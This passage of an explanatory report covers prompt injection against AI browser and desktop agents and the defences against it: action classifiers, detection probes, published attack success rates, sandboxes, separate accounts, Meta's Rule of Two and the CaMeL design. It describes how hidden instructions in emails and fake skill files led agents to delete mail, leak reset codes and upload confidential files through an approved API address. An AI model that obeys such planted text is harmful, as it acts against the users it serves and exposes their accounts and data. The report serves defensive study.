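The classifier would receive the user's request for a summary and the agent's proposed visit to the reset page. It should block the visit because a summary doesn't require it, and it would not need to read the malicious email to detect that. A request to "sort out anything that needs doing" would be harder, because the classifier would have to decide whether such vague consent covers a password reset. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved that kind of decision.

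All three methods work less well if the attacker requests the reset from another computer, as in Zenity's takeovers. The agent then only has to open the newest message, which is part of summarising the mail. The first action that looks wrong is sending the code to the attacker, so the protection depends on stopping that step.

### Whether users should have to judge the risk

Willison (2025) argued in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. The experiment with paid testers supports him, since most of them approved a plainly dangerous command, and a hidden instruction in an email is much harder to notice.

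Anthropic concludes that software should do most of the checking. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He had earlier objected that protections based on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time.

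His objection is stronger for attacks than for accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is not trying to get past the classifier, so stopping five mistakes in six is a large improvement on stopping almost none. But an attacker can study the classifier and keep trying. Nineteen days after his comment, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

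Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it recommends that users review actions themselves when the consequences are serious. In Chrome, it advises users to closely supervise work that involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

It seems most sensible to let the classifier handle routine steps and have a person confirm the few that are hard to reverse, such as permanent deletions. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* similarly wanted the agent to do routine work and leave important decisions to them. People might also read prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them, although Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

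Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including messages and purchases, and makes no exception for actions its classifier approved. Willison prefers to keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach, so that a wrong approval, whether by a person or a model, can do less harm.

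## How often hidden instructions still succeed

Anthropic uses three defences to protect the user's accounts from hidden instructions. It trains its models to ignore such instructions, runs probes that look for them in whatever the agent reads, and uses the action classifier as the last defence. Developers test these defences by attacking their own agents and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work.

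Success rates for hidden instructions are comparable only if they come from the same test, because an attempt can mean a single email or the hundredth message from a program that has learned from 99 failures.

### Training on attacks that worked

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on simulated web pages that contain hidden instructions. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Claude earns a reward for recognising the hidden instruction and refusing to follow it, even if the text looks official or urgent.

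The attacks come from a library that Anthropic compiles from its own automated attackers, outside specialists and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and improve the deployed safeguards.

Other developers do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to generate instructions designed to extract sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's original request.

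This kind of training works best against attacks that resemble known ones. A model may also learn to resist unfamiliar attacks, but a developer can measure that only by testing the model on attacks left out of the training.

### Probes that scan what the agent reads

The probes from the previous section check the result of each tool call, such as the text of an email or a screenshot of a page, for signs of an attack. These signs include hidden text, an altered image or a misleading button. If a probe detects an attack, Claude receives a warning and should treat the material with suspicion, checking with the user if necessary. Claude still receives the suspicious text, so a correct detection helps only if Claude acts on the warning.

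Anthropic first deployed its probes with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that probes cut attackers' success rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 4.1% in a coding test. In a desktop test, where the agent worked through screenshots and clicks, they cut the rate only from 6.2% to 3.8%. Attackers got through at least once in nine of the 14 desktop scenarios, with or without the probes.

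### Three tests of Claude in the browser

Anthropic has published three main rounds of results for its browser agent since the pilot. Each used different attacks and counted them differently.

| Test | Attempts | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | 100 per environment, counting only attacks the model encountered | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
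| August 2026 | 10 in each of 129 scenarios, counting only attacks that reached the model | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | As above | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a successful attack in which an email, apparently from the user's employer, asked for messages to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack and reduced the success rate of a separate set of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7% to 0%.

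The November test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques Anthropic already knew to be effective. The August 2026 test used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack a company's own systems. The red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026).

Attack success rates depend on the test, so the three results of 11.2%, 1.4% and zero do not show a steady fall. By August 2026, Anthropic's older test had become too easy for its newer models, which resisted every attack without added safeguards. @IT reports that Opus 4.5 with probes also had an attack success rate of 0% on that test. On the replacement test, attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time.

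The improvement within the newer test is more convincing because both models faced the same scenarios. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With probes and the action classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. That is about four of 1,290 attempts, if every attempt against Fable 5 reached the model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and says they were all in low-severity scenarios.

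The published attack success rate excludes attempts in which Claude finishes the task without opening the malicious message. This is a reasonable way to measure resistance, since an unopened message doesn't test it. But it also means that the share of all planted messages that harm a user would be lower than the published rate.

### How much the added safeguards contribute

The July system card gives a more detailed breakdown for the same number of browser scenarios. The models in the table used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier.

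| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

More capable models are not always harder to fool. Mythos 5 was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, while the smaller Sonnet 5 was the least vulnerable. The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are also the strongest evidence that the added safeguards work, because the safeguards stopped nearly all of the attacks that would otherwise have fooled these two models.

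These safeguards are part of the product. VentureBeat (2026) points out that developers who reach a Claude model through Anthropic's programming interface, as OpenClaw does, do not get them. For an OpenClaw user who connects Opus 5, the 3.7% result is therefore a better guide than the 0% result, although OpenClaw gives the model different tools and instructions, which could make the rate higher or lower.

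Even the 0% has a margin of error. The ten attempts at each scenario tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to treat the test as 129 observations than as 1,290. Zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They are not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions to attack AI agents, has a benchmark that covers several companies' models. It built the benchmark with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. In 28 scenarios involving coding, desktop control and other tools, competitors tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic used a version with 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

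The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, according to Anthropic's tests.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

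Anthropic tested its Claude models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference should not have favoured Claude. Anthropic does not consider its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comparable, because some of the attacks had been developed against that model.

OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, which used GPT-Red, ranked its three models in the opposite order from the attacks by Gray Swan's competitors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna was therefore the most resistant model in OpenAI's tests, although it had been the least resistant to Gray Swan's competitors. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could choose the wrong model.

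### What the newer system cards report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the company's internal test, 0.21% of hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark. Sol scored 27.0% on OpenAI's version and 20.0% on Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's attacks were harder. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on. The results show a large improvement over Sol, but they don't show whether Astra or Opus 5 is more resistant.

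OpenAI also gave its models a browsing task on a computer that had a simulated message board but no internet connection. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra looked at and interacted with the board in some runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often Sol would fail in ordinary use.

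Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt injection test, but the card's summary adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Cheaper models matter too, because people often choose them for routine work such as sorting mail. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's leading models in resisting attackers who adapt to its responses. It was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it controlled a desktop through the screen.

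### Developers without a comparable figure

These tests have no industry standard. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic gave a success rate for attacks on a browser agent. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connectors. The Astra card gives more results, but its main prompt injection figures combine different kinds of tasks, so a user of ChatGPT's Chrome extension still cannot tell how often attacks through web pages succeed.

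Google said that Gemini 3 had become more resistant to hidden instructions but gave no success rate for attacks, and no rate for Gemini 4 seems to be public either. Google has published rates for older models. SecurityWeek reported that an automated attack on an email assistant worked 99.8% of the time with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% with Gemini 2.5, but these results are too old to apply to a current Gemini agent.

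Meta reported that LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools that developers can add to a model, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark with 97 tasks. This result does not show how safe Meta's own agents are when they work in a user's browser.

When a company publishes no figure, users have no evidence from the company about whether its product is safe. A company that publishes a bad result may look worse than one that publishes nothing.

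### What repeated attempts achieve

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success and all attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − 0.997^200 ≈ 45%.

The measurements show that repeated attempts do not all have the same, independent chance of success. If they did, an attacker who kept trying would have almost even odds of succeeding, even at a rate that looks negligible for one message.

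The clearest example comes from Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, when it controlled a desktop. VentureBeat reported them in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78% after eight attempts and been close to 100% long before 200.

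Those two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later desktop tests used 14 scenarios. The attack probably worked within a few tries in some scenarios and failed in the others no matter how often it was repeated.

Opus 5 shows the same pattern at a much lower success rate. In its desktop test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

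An average rate can therefore overstate the risk for some tasks and understate it for others. For most of the tasks in that test, all 200 attempts failed. For one task, the chance of success per attempt was about 7.5%, about 14 times the average. A user who regularly gives an agent such a task is in much more danger than the average suggests.

An attacker can also spread repeated attempts across many people instead of sending 200 emails to one. Anthropic notes that a single instruction on a public page can affect every agent that reads it. If many people use the same product for similar tasks, a message that works on one of their agents may work on many. An attacker could use their own account, where failures have no consequences, to find a task on which the agent is vulnerable, and then send the finished message once to each victim.

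### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

The results for Opus 5 led to some confident claims. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explains that the 0% result depends on auto mode. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's own announcement was more careful and described prompt injection as a moving target.

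The safeguards stopped attacks that had succeeded nearly a third of the time against Mythos 5. Anthropic also says it kept the browser scenarios out of Claude's training, so the models had not simply memorised them. Real attackers face a harder task than those in Anthropic's tests, who usually have many attempts and can study the scenarios. A real attacker rarely knows exactly how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every attempt.

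However, the browser attackers built their attacks against Opus 4.7 and, unlike real attackers, could not revise them after seeing how Opus 5 or its safeguards responded. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its desktop test is stricter in this respect because the automated attacker adapted directly to the test cases. Even so, only 0.25% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with probes and extended thinking, though the test had just 14 scenarios.

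Anthropic also designed, ran and graded the browser test, and it sells the product. It publishes unflattering results, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5, so it is less likely to be hiding bad ones. The larger concern is that a company can test only the attacks its staff and contractors think of.

Outside researchers have often found other attacks that work. Soon after Cowork launched in January 2026, PromptArmor showed that a file disguised as a skill could make Cowork send a user's confidential documents to an attacker, according to VentureBeat. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. This demonstration and Zenity's account takeovers came before the current safeguards, so they are weak evidence about the security of today's product.

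Johann Rehberger, who does not work for Anthropic, reports that his attack on auto mode in Claude Code usually worked against Opus 5. Weeks earlier, attacks on the same model in the browser had a 0% success rate with auto mode on. Coding agents can run commands, which may give an attacker more options, and nobody seems to have published a version of the attack for Claude in Chrome. But his result is hard to dismiss because the browser uses the same mechanism.

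An attacker who reuses a known trick against Claude in Chrome with auto mode on now has a very small chance of success. It is still unknown how often an attacker would succeed after working on that product for weeks, so the evidence does not show that the problem is "nearly solved".

### Independent tests in 2026

Independent tests could show how often hidden instructions still succeed, but no published test from 2026 seems to report a success rate for attacks that outsiders adapted to a current browser agent with all its defences on. The nearest evidence is incomplete. Rehberger adapted his attack to a current model but tested a coding agent rather than a browser agent. Gray Swan's competitors developed their own attacks, but the benchmark replays a fixed selection of them.

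Another benchmark, LivePI, compares models without their products' safeguards. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard, gives these results from May.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

Newer versions have replaced several of these models, and the leaderboard does not show whether the attacks adapted to each model. Still, the results suggest that connecting a model without added protections to an agent such as OpenClaw is much riskier than Anthropic's figures for its own protected products imply.

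Anthropic ran a week-long bounty for Opus 4.8 in which outside red-teamers tried to plant instructions that the live model would follow. It was still setting up an equivalent bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card in July.

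## Sandboxes, separate accounts and limits on data flow

Nobody yet knows how often a patient attacker would fool a current agent with all its defences on. Developers therefore also limit what a fooled agent can do, by controlling which files, programs, accounts and network addresses it can reach. These limits can work even if the model never detects the attack.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is an isolated environment that ordinary software maintains around the agent or the programs it runs. Inside it, the agent can open files only in chosen folders and can't alter programs elsewhere on the computer. It can connect only to network addresses on an approved list (an allowlist), so it can't send a document directly to an attacker's server.

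Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack from an internal exercise in February 2026 that only this kind of limit could stop. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that looked like routine set-up work. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. Training and classifiers were little help because they rely on comparing the agent's actions with the user's wishes, and the user had pasted in the instruction.

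Claude Code can run its commands in a sandbox, where by default they can read files but can write only in the project folder and have no network access. The sandbox would have left the employee's credentials readable, but the blocked network would have kept them on the computer. Sandboxing also cut approval prompts by 84%, since users no longer had to approve each harmless step. When Claude needs something outside the sandbox, the user still has to decide whether to allow it, so these requests have the same weakness as other approvals.

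### Forms of sandbox

Products differ mainly in how much of a computer they separate from the user's own.

| Form | How it separates the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The operating system restricts one program's files and connections | The user or the agent's software may grant exceptions |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files and other programs | It usually shares the core of the operating system, so a flaw there could let it out |
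| Virtual machine | Software imitates a whole computer with its own operating system | It is slower to start, and security software outside cannot see in |
| Developer's cloud | The agent's code runs on the company's computers | Files that the agent opens leave the user's computer |
| Spare computer | The agent has its own hardware | The owner has to maintain it and keep it apart from the home network |

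Products often combine these forms. In an ordinary chat on claude.ai, Claude runs the code it writes in a container that sits on Anthropic's servers and lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, an extra layer that handles most requests a program would otherwise make to the operating system's shared core.

Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from people who are trying to protect the computer. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The reason was that the isolation used to contain Claude also blocked monitoring from outside. Anthropic lets administrators export logs of what happened, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

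A spare computer is a good place to run OpenClaw, which many people run without any other sandbox. An infostealer on that computer would find the agent's credentials but not the passwords saved in the owner's everyday browser. But a separate computer doesn't limit which accounts the agent can use. Summer Yue's agent ran on a separate Mac mini but still deleted mail from her main inbox.

### What Cowork isolates

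Cowork's isolation has changed considerably since its launch in January 2026. At first, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could see nothing on the disk except the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings. The user's credentials stayed in the operating system's keychain, outside the virtual machine, which received a token with fewer rights that was valid for one session.

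If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only the code that Claude runs in it. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer, partly because some need to reach other local programs. Those connectors now have the same rights as any other software the user installs.

Researchers at Pluto Security examined this local version and found that the main service inside the virtual machine ran with full administrator rights and no firewall. The protection came from the isolation of the virtual machine and from network controls outside it. When the researchers had Claude try to open a direct connection from inside the machine, the attempt failed.

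Cowork began running sessions on Anthropic's servers on July 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Since October 6, all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run there. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still describes a switch for running tasks locally, but the newer interface that combines chat and Cowork does not have it.

Each Claude Cowork cloud session runs in a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's home or company network, and Anthropic removes the environment when the session ends. This protects the user's computer from code that Claude writes. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that much of what people ask Cowork to do happens outside this environment.

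| What Claude does | Where it happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | Temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | Session isolation and the network allowlist |
| Works on local files | User's computer, through the desktop app | The folders the user has connected |
| Uses a connector | The connected service | The token's limits and the user's permission settings |
| Uses a browser | The desktop app or the user's own Chrome | Site permissions and the action checks |
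| Uses the screen | User's real desktop | App permissions, with no sandbox |

Cowork's network allowlist does not apply to connectors, web searches, Claude in Chrome or the tool that fetches web pages, although that tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. Someone who restricts Cowork's network access may therefore still have an agent that reads web pages written by strangers and sends email.

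The move to the cloud also reduces privacy, because any local file that Claude opens for a task now goes to Anthropic's servers. A scheduled task can also run while the user's computer is off and nobody is watching.

### Why computer use happens outside the sandbox

People turn on computer use so that Claude can operate programs that have no connector, using the files and logins already in them. A sealed copy of the desktop would lack those files and logins, so Anthropic lets Claude work on the real desktop.

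Computer use undermines some of Cowork's other limits. If a user connects only a folder of invoices but lets Claude operate a word processor, Claude can use the program's menu to open, change or delete files in any other folder. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't cover computer use.

Running computer use on a spare computer or in a virtual machine with its own desktop would contain it. But the user would have to install the programs there and sign in to accounts again, which brings back much of the risk to those accounts. Anthropic suggests the simpler precaution of closing any file or app with sensitive information before Claude starts, because Claude works from screenshots.

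### How files left Cowork through an approved address

Two days after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor showed that a sandbox could work as designed and still let an attacker take the user's files. Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to nearly every internet address, but it had to allow connections to Anthropic's API because Claude cannot work without it.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file found online. The file looks like a skill but contains a hidden instruction and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asks Claude to analyze the documents, Claude follows the instruction and uses the key to upload one of them to that account. In the demonstration, the uploaded document was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

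Cowork never asked for approval. The network control checked only where the data was going, and Anthropic was an approved destination. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, calls the method a "creative workaround", but Johann Rehberger had already reported the same way to get data out of Claude's chat product. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged that report without fixing the problem.

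Anthropic later added a filter inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to the Anthropic API. The filter passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that Cowork session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put the filter in the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

The fix blocks this attack route. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, but now says that each entry permits everything the agent can do at that address. For example, an approved site that accepts uploads can receive stolen files. Pluto Security found that the local version decrypted only traffic to Anthropic. For other approved addresses, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, it checked the destination and let the traffic through without decrypting it. A similar attack might have worked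 at those addresses if an attacker supplied a key, but Pluto does not report trying one. Anthropic's account covers the local virtual machine, and the company has not said whether the cloud environment uses the same filter.

### Harm through an account the agent may use

Even a perfect sandbox would not be enough to protect the hotel booking. Claude could run on a sealed computer at Anthropic with no access to the user's disk, but it would still need to reach the hotel's website to change the date. If a hidden instruction made it cancel the booking instead, the sandbox would allow the request because it would go to the same approved address with the same valid session.

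A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on, but it can't distinguish wanted changes to an account from unwanted ones. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The limits on those actions have to come from the account itself, or from software that can identify what the agent is about to do.

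### What separate accounts add

The user can give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs. A stranger can still write to the agent's address and may fool the model, but the agent then has little private mail to leak or delete. Replies also come from the agent's address, so recipients can see who sent them. However, the agent can't search the user's old mail, so if it needs a receipt from years ago, the user has to find and forward it.

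A separate browser profile keeps an agent from using the logins in the user's own browser. Cowork's built-in browser has its own cookies and starts without access to the user's logins. Claude in Chrome puts its tabs in a separate group, but Pluto Security points out that this separation is only visual, because the tabs share the user's cookies. For people who already had the Chrome extension, it remains Cowork's default, so they have to choose the built-in browser themselves.

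The built-in browser can lose much of its advantage on the first day if the user accepts its offer to import cookies, which keep the user signed in. When the browser launched in August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* said that banking, email and single sign-on sites were left out unless the user chose to include them. But Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* now says that every site in the list starts selected, with those sensitive sites labelled and shown first. If the current page is right, a user who accepts the list without reading it gives the agent a signed-in mailbox and perhaps a bank session. Logins in this browser carry over to later sessions on the same computer.

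ChatGPT's desktop browser is also separate from the user's own, but handles sign-in differently. According to MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, the ChatGPT browser keeps the login process separate from the model and checks the login page for signs of phishing.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing what it reads. The local version of Cowork could open a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. The last option lets an agent sort documents without being able to delete them. A mail service may offer a token with similar limits.

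If an agent needs to buy things, the user can put a card with a low spending limit on the shopping account. The bank then refuses any larger charge, whatever the model does. This would have capped the loss in Zenity's Amazon demonstration if the account held no other card, but it would not have stopped a small order to the attacker's address.

| Measure | Deletion of the user's mail | Theft of a reset code | Unwanted purchase |
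|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own mailbox | Prevents it, if the agent cannot open the main mailbox | Prevents it, if codes go only to the main mailbox | No effect |
| Separate browser profile | Prevents it, if the user's mail is not signed in there | Same condition | Prevents it, if no shop or payment account is signed in there |
| Read-only mail access | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Card with a low limit | No effect | No effect | Caps the loss |

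These entries follow from how each measure works. No published trial seems to have compared them.

### Keeping reset codes away from the agent

Read-only access stops an agent from deleting mail but does little against the account takeovers described earlier, which require only that the agent can read a sign-in code and send it out.

Giving the agent its own mailbox solves this if no service uses that address for sign-in or recovery. Most people have dozens of accounts tied to their existing address, so it is easier to give the agent a new address than to move the accounts. The user can set the main mailbox to forward only mail from chosen senders, such as an airline or a colleague. A rule that forwards everything except messages that look like security codes would be much weaker, because some codes would get through.

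A rule that forwards email from chosen senders can also pass password reset codes to the agent, because an airline, for example, may send them from the same address as its itineraries. For such a service, the user can forward messages by hand, or protect the account with a passkey and turn off recovery by email.

With this arrangement, Zenity's attack on Slack would not have given the attacker the sign-in code, because the code would have arrived in a mailbox the agent could not open. The user has to keep that mailbox out of the agent's browser as well as its connectors. When the agent legitimately needs a code, the user has to supply it, so some tasks can no longer run unattended.

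### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the choice between such measures into a rule for anyone who configures an agent. It identifies three properties:

- the agent processes text that a stranger may have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all of them, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

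The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage that involves no leak, such as deleting a mailbox, which counts as changing something. Meta's example, Email-Bot, has all three properties because it reads new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Its owner could let it draft replies but not send them, or let it send freely but read mail only from known senders. The second option is safe only while those senders' accounts are secure.

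The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post publicly can still publish an attacker's message, even if it has no private data. An agent that never reads strangers' text can still delete the wrong folder. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection.

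Memory can carry untrusted text from one session into another, which complicates the rule's phrase "in one session". A user might let an agent read the web in the morning and send private mail in a separate session that afternoon. If the agent saved a false note to its memory in the morning, that note would be part of the afternoon session. The experiments on poisoned memory described earlier show that agents often act on such notes, so under a strict reading of the rule, a memory file would have to count as untrusted text.

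### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that keeps the abilities the Rule of Two would take away but controls how information moves between them. CaMeL works in these steps.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the task and never reads an email or a web page.
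2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. If the program needs a fact from a stranger's text, such as a date in an email, a separate reading model extracts it. This model has no tools, so a hidden instruction can make it return a wrong value but cannot make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter gives each value a label that records where it came from and who may receive it. Anything calculated from that value keeps the label.
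5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

A stranger's text can therefore never add a step to the plan, as it can in an ordinary agent.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated mail, banking and travel accounts. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, about a twelfth fewer than the 84% that an agent without the defence completed. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.

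The guarantee follows from how the interpreter works, not from a measured attack success rate, so a more cleverly worded attack doesn't weaken it. But it covers only what the policies forbid, and someone has to write those policies correctly for every tool. It also doesn't ensure the data is true. If a fraudulent email gives a new bank account number for the plumber, the reading model may extract that number correctly, and the payment is safe only if the policy blocks payments to account numbers that came from email.

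The design doesn't fit some requests well, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the instructions are in untrusted text that the planning model cannot read.

### A one-time code that fits only one website

A label could protect the six-digit code in the hotel example. The following steps apply CaMeL's method to that code, although there seems to be no published test of the method on sign-in codes.

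1. The user asks the agent to move the booking to Saturday. The planning model writes a program that signs in at the hotel's website, fetches the newest code from the hotel, enters it and changes the date.
2. The mail tool returns the hotel's message. Ordinary software verifies which domain sent it and labels the contents: from the hotel, for use only in the sign-in form at the hotel's web address, valid for ten minutes.
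3. The reading model extracts the six digits, which keep the label.
4. The program asks the browser tool to type them. The interpreter checks the page's real address against the label, finds that they match and allows the typing.
5. The interpreter refuses any call that would put the digits in an email, a chat message, an image address or a form on another site.

If another message in the mailbox contains an instruction to send the code to a stranger, the program won't include that step, because the planning model never reads the message. Even if a badly written program included a step to forward the code, the label would block it. The label would also stop the agent from typing the code into a fake copy of the hotel's site, a protection that passkeys have but ordinary codes lack.

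This depends on knowing which sender belongs to which website. Many companies send their codes through another firm's mail service, so someone would have to maintain a reliable list. The label must also stay on the code whenever the program copies or changes it. If the program could copy the digits one at a time into an unlabelled note, or visit a different web page for each digit, an attacker could reconstruct the code without the agent sending it whole.

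The label would not protect the sign-in code if the agent could also see the code another way, such as in a notification in a screenshot, which has no label. A label would not have helped in Zenity's demonstration either, because the attacker's script ran in the open Gmail page and read the messages directly. For the protection to work, the mailbox would have to be reachable only through the tool that adds labels. The label no longer helps once the sign-in succeeds, so the program needs other rules for what happens inside the hotel account.

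### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues argue that agent developers could borrow many of these protections from operating systems. An operating system restricts what a user's programs can do because the computer should stay secure even if the user falls for a trick. In their comparison, the model corresponds to the fallible user, and the runtime should act as the core of the operating system, checking each request before carrying it out.

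The researchers attacked OpenClaw and three alternatives to find out how far existing agents follow this principle. They installed each agent on a virtual machine and restored it to the same clean state before every attack. A monitor in the operating system recorded which files and connections the agent used, so they did not have to rely on the agent's report. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal at least once in three attempts.

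Five of the 16 attacks tested whether the attacker could escape a sandbox or reach protected parts of the system. Some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant function.

| Agent | Approach | Successful attacks | Successful sandbox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many functions, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
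| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as the main aim | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
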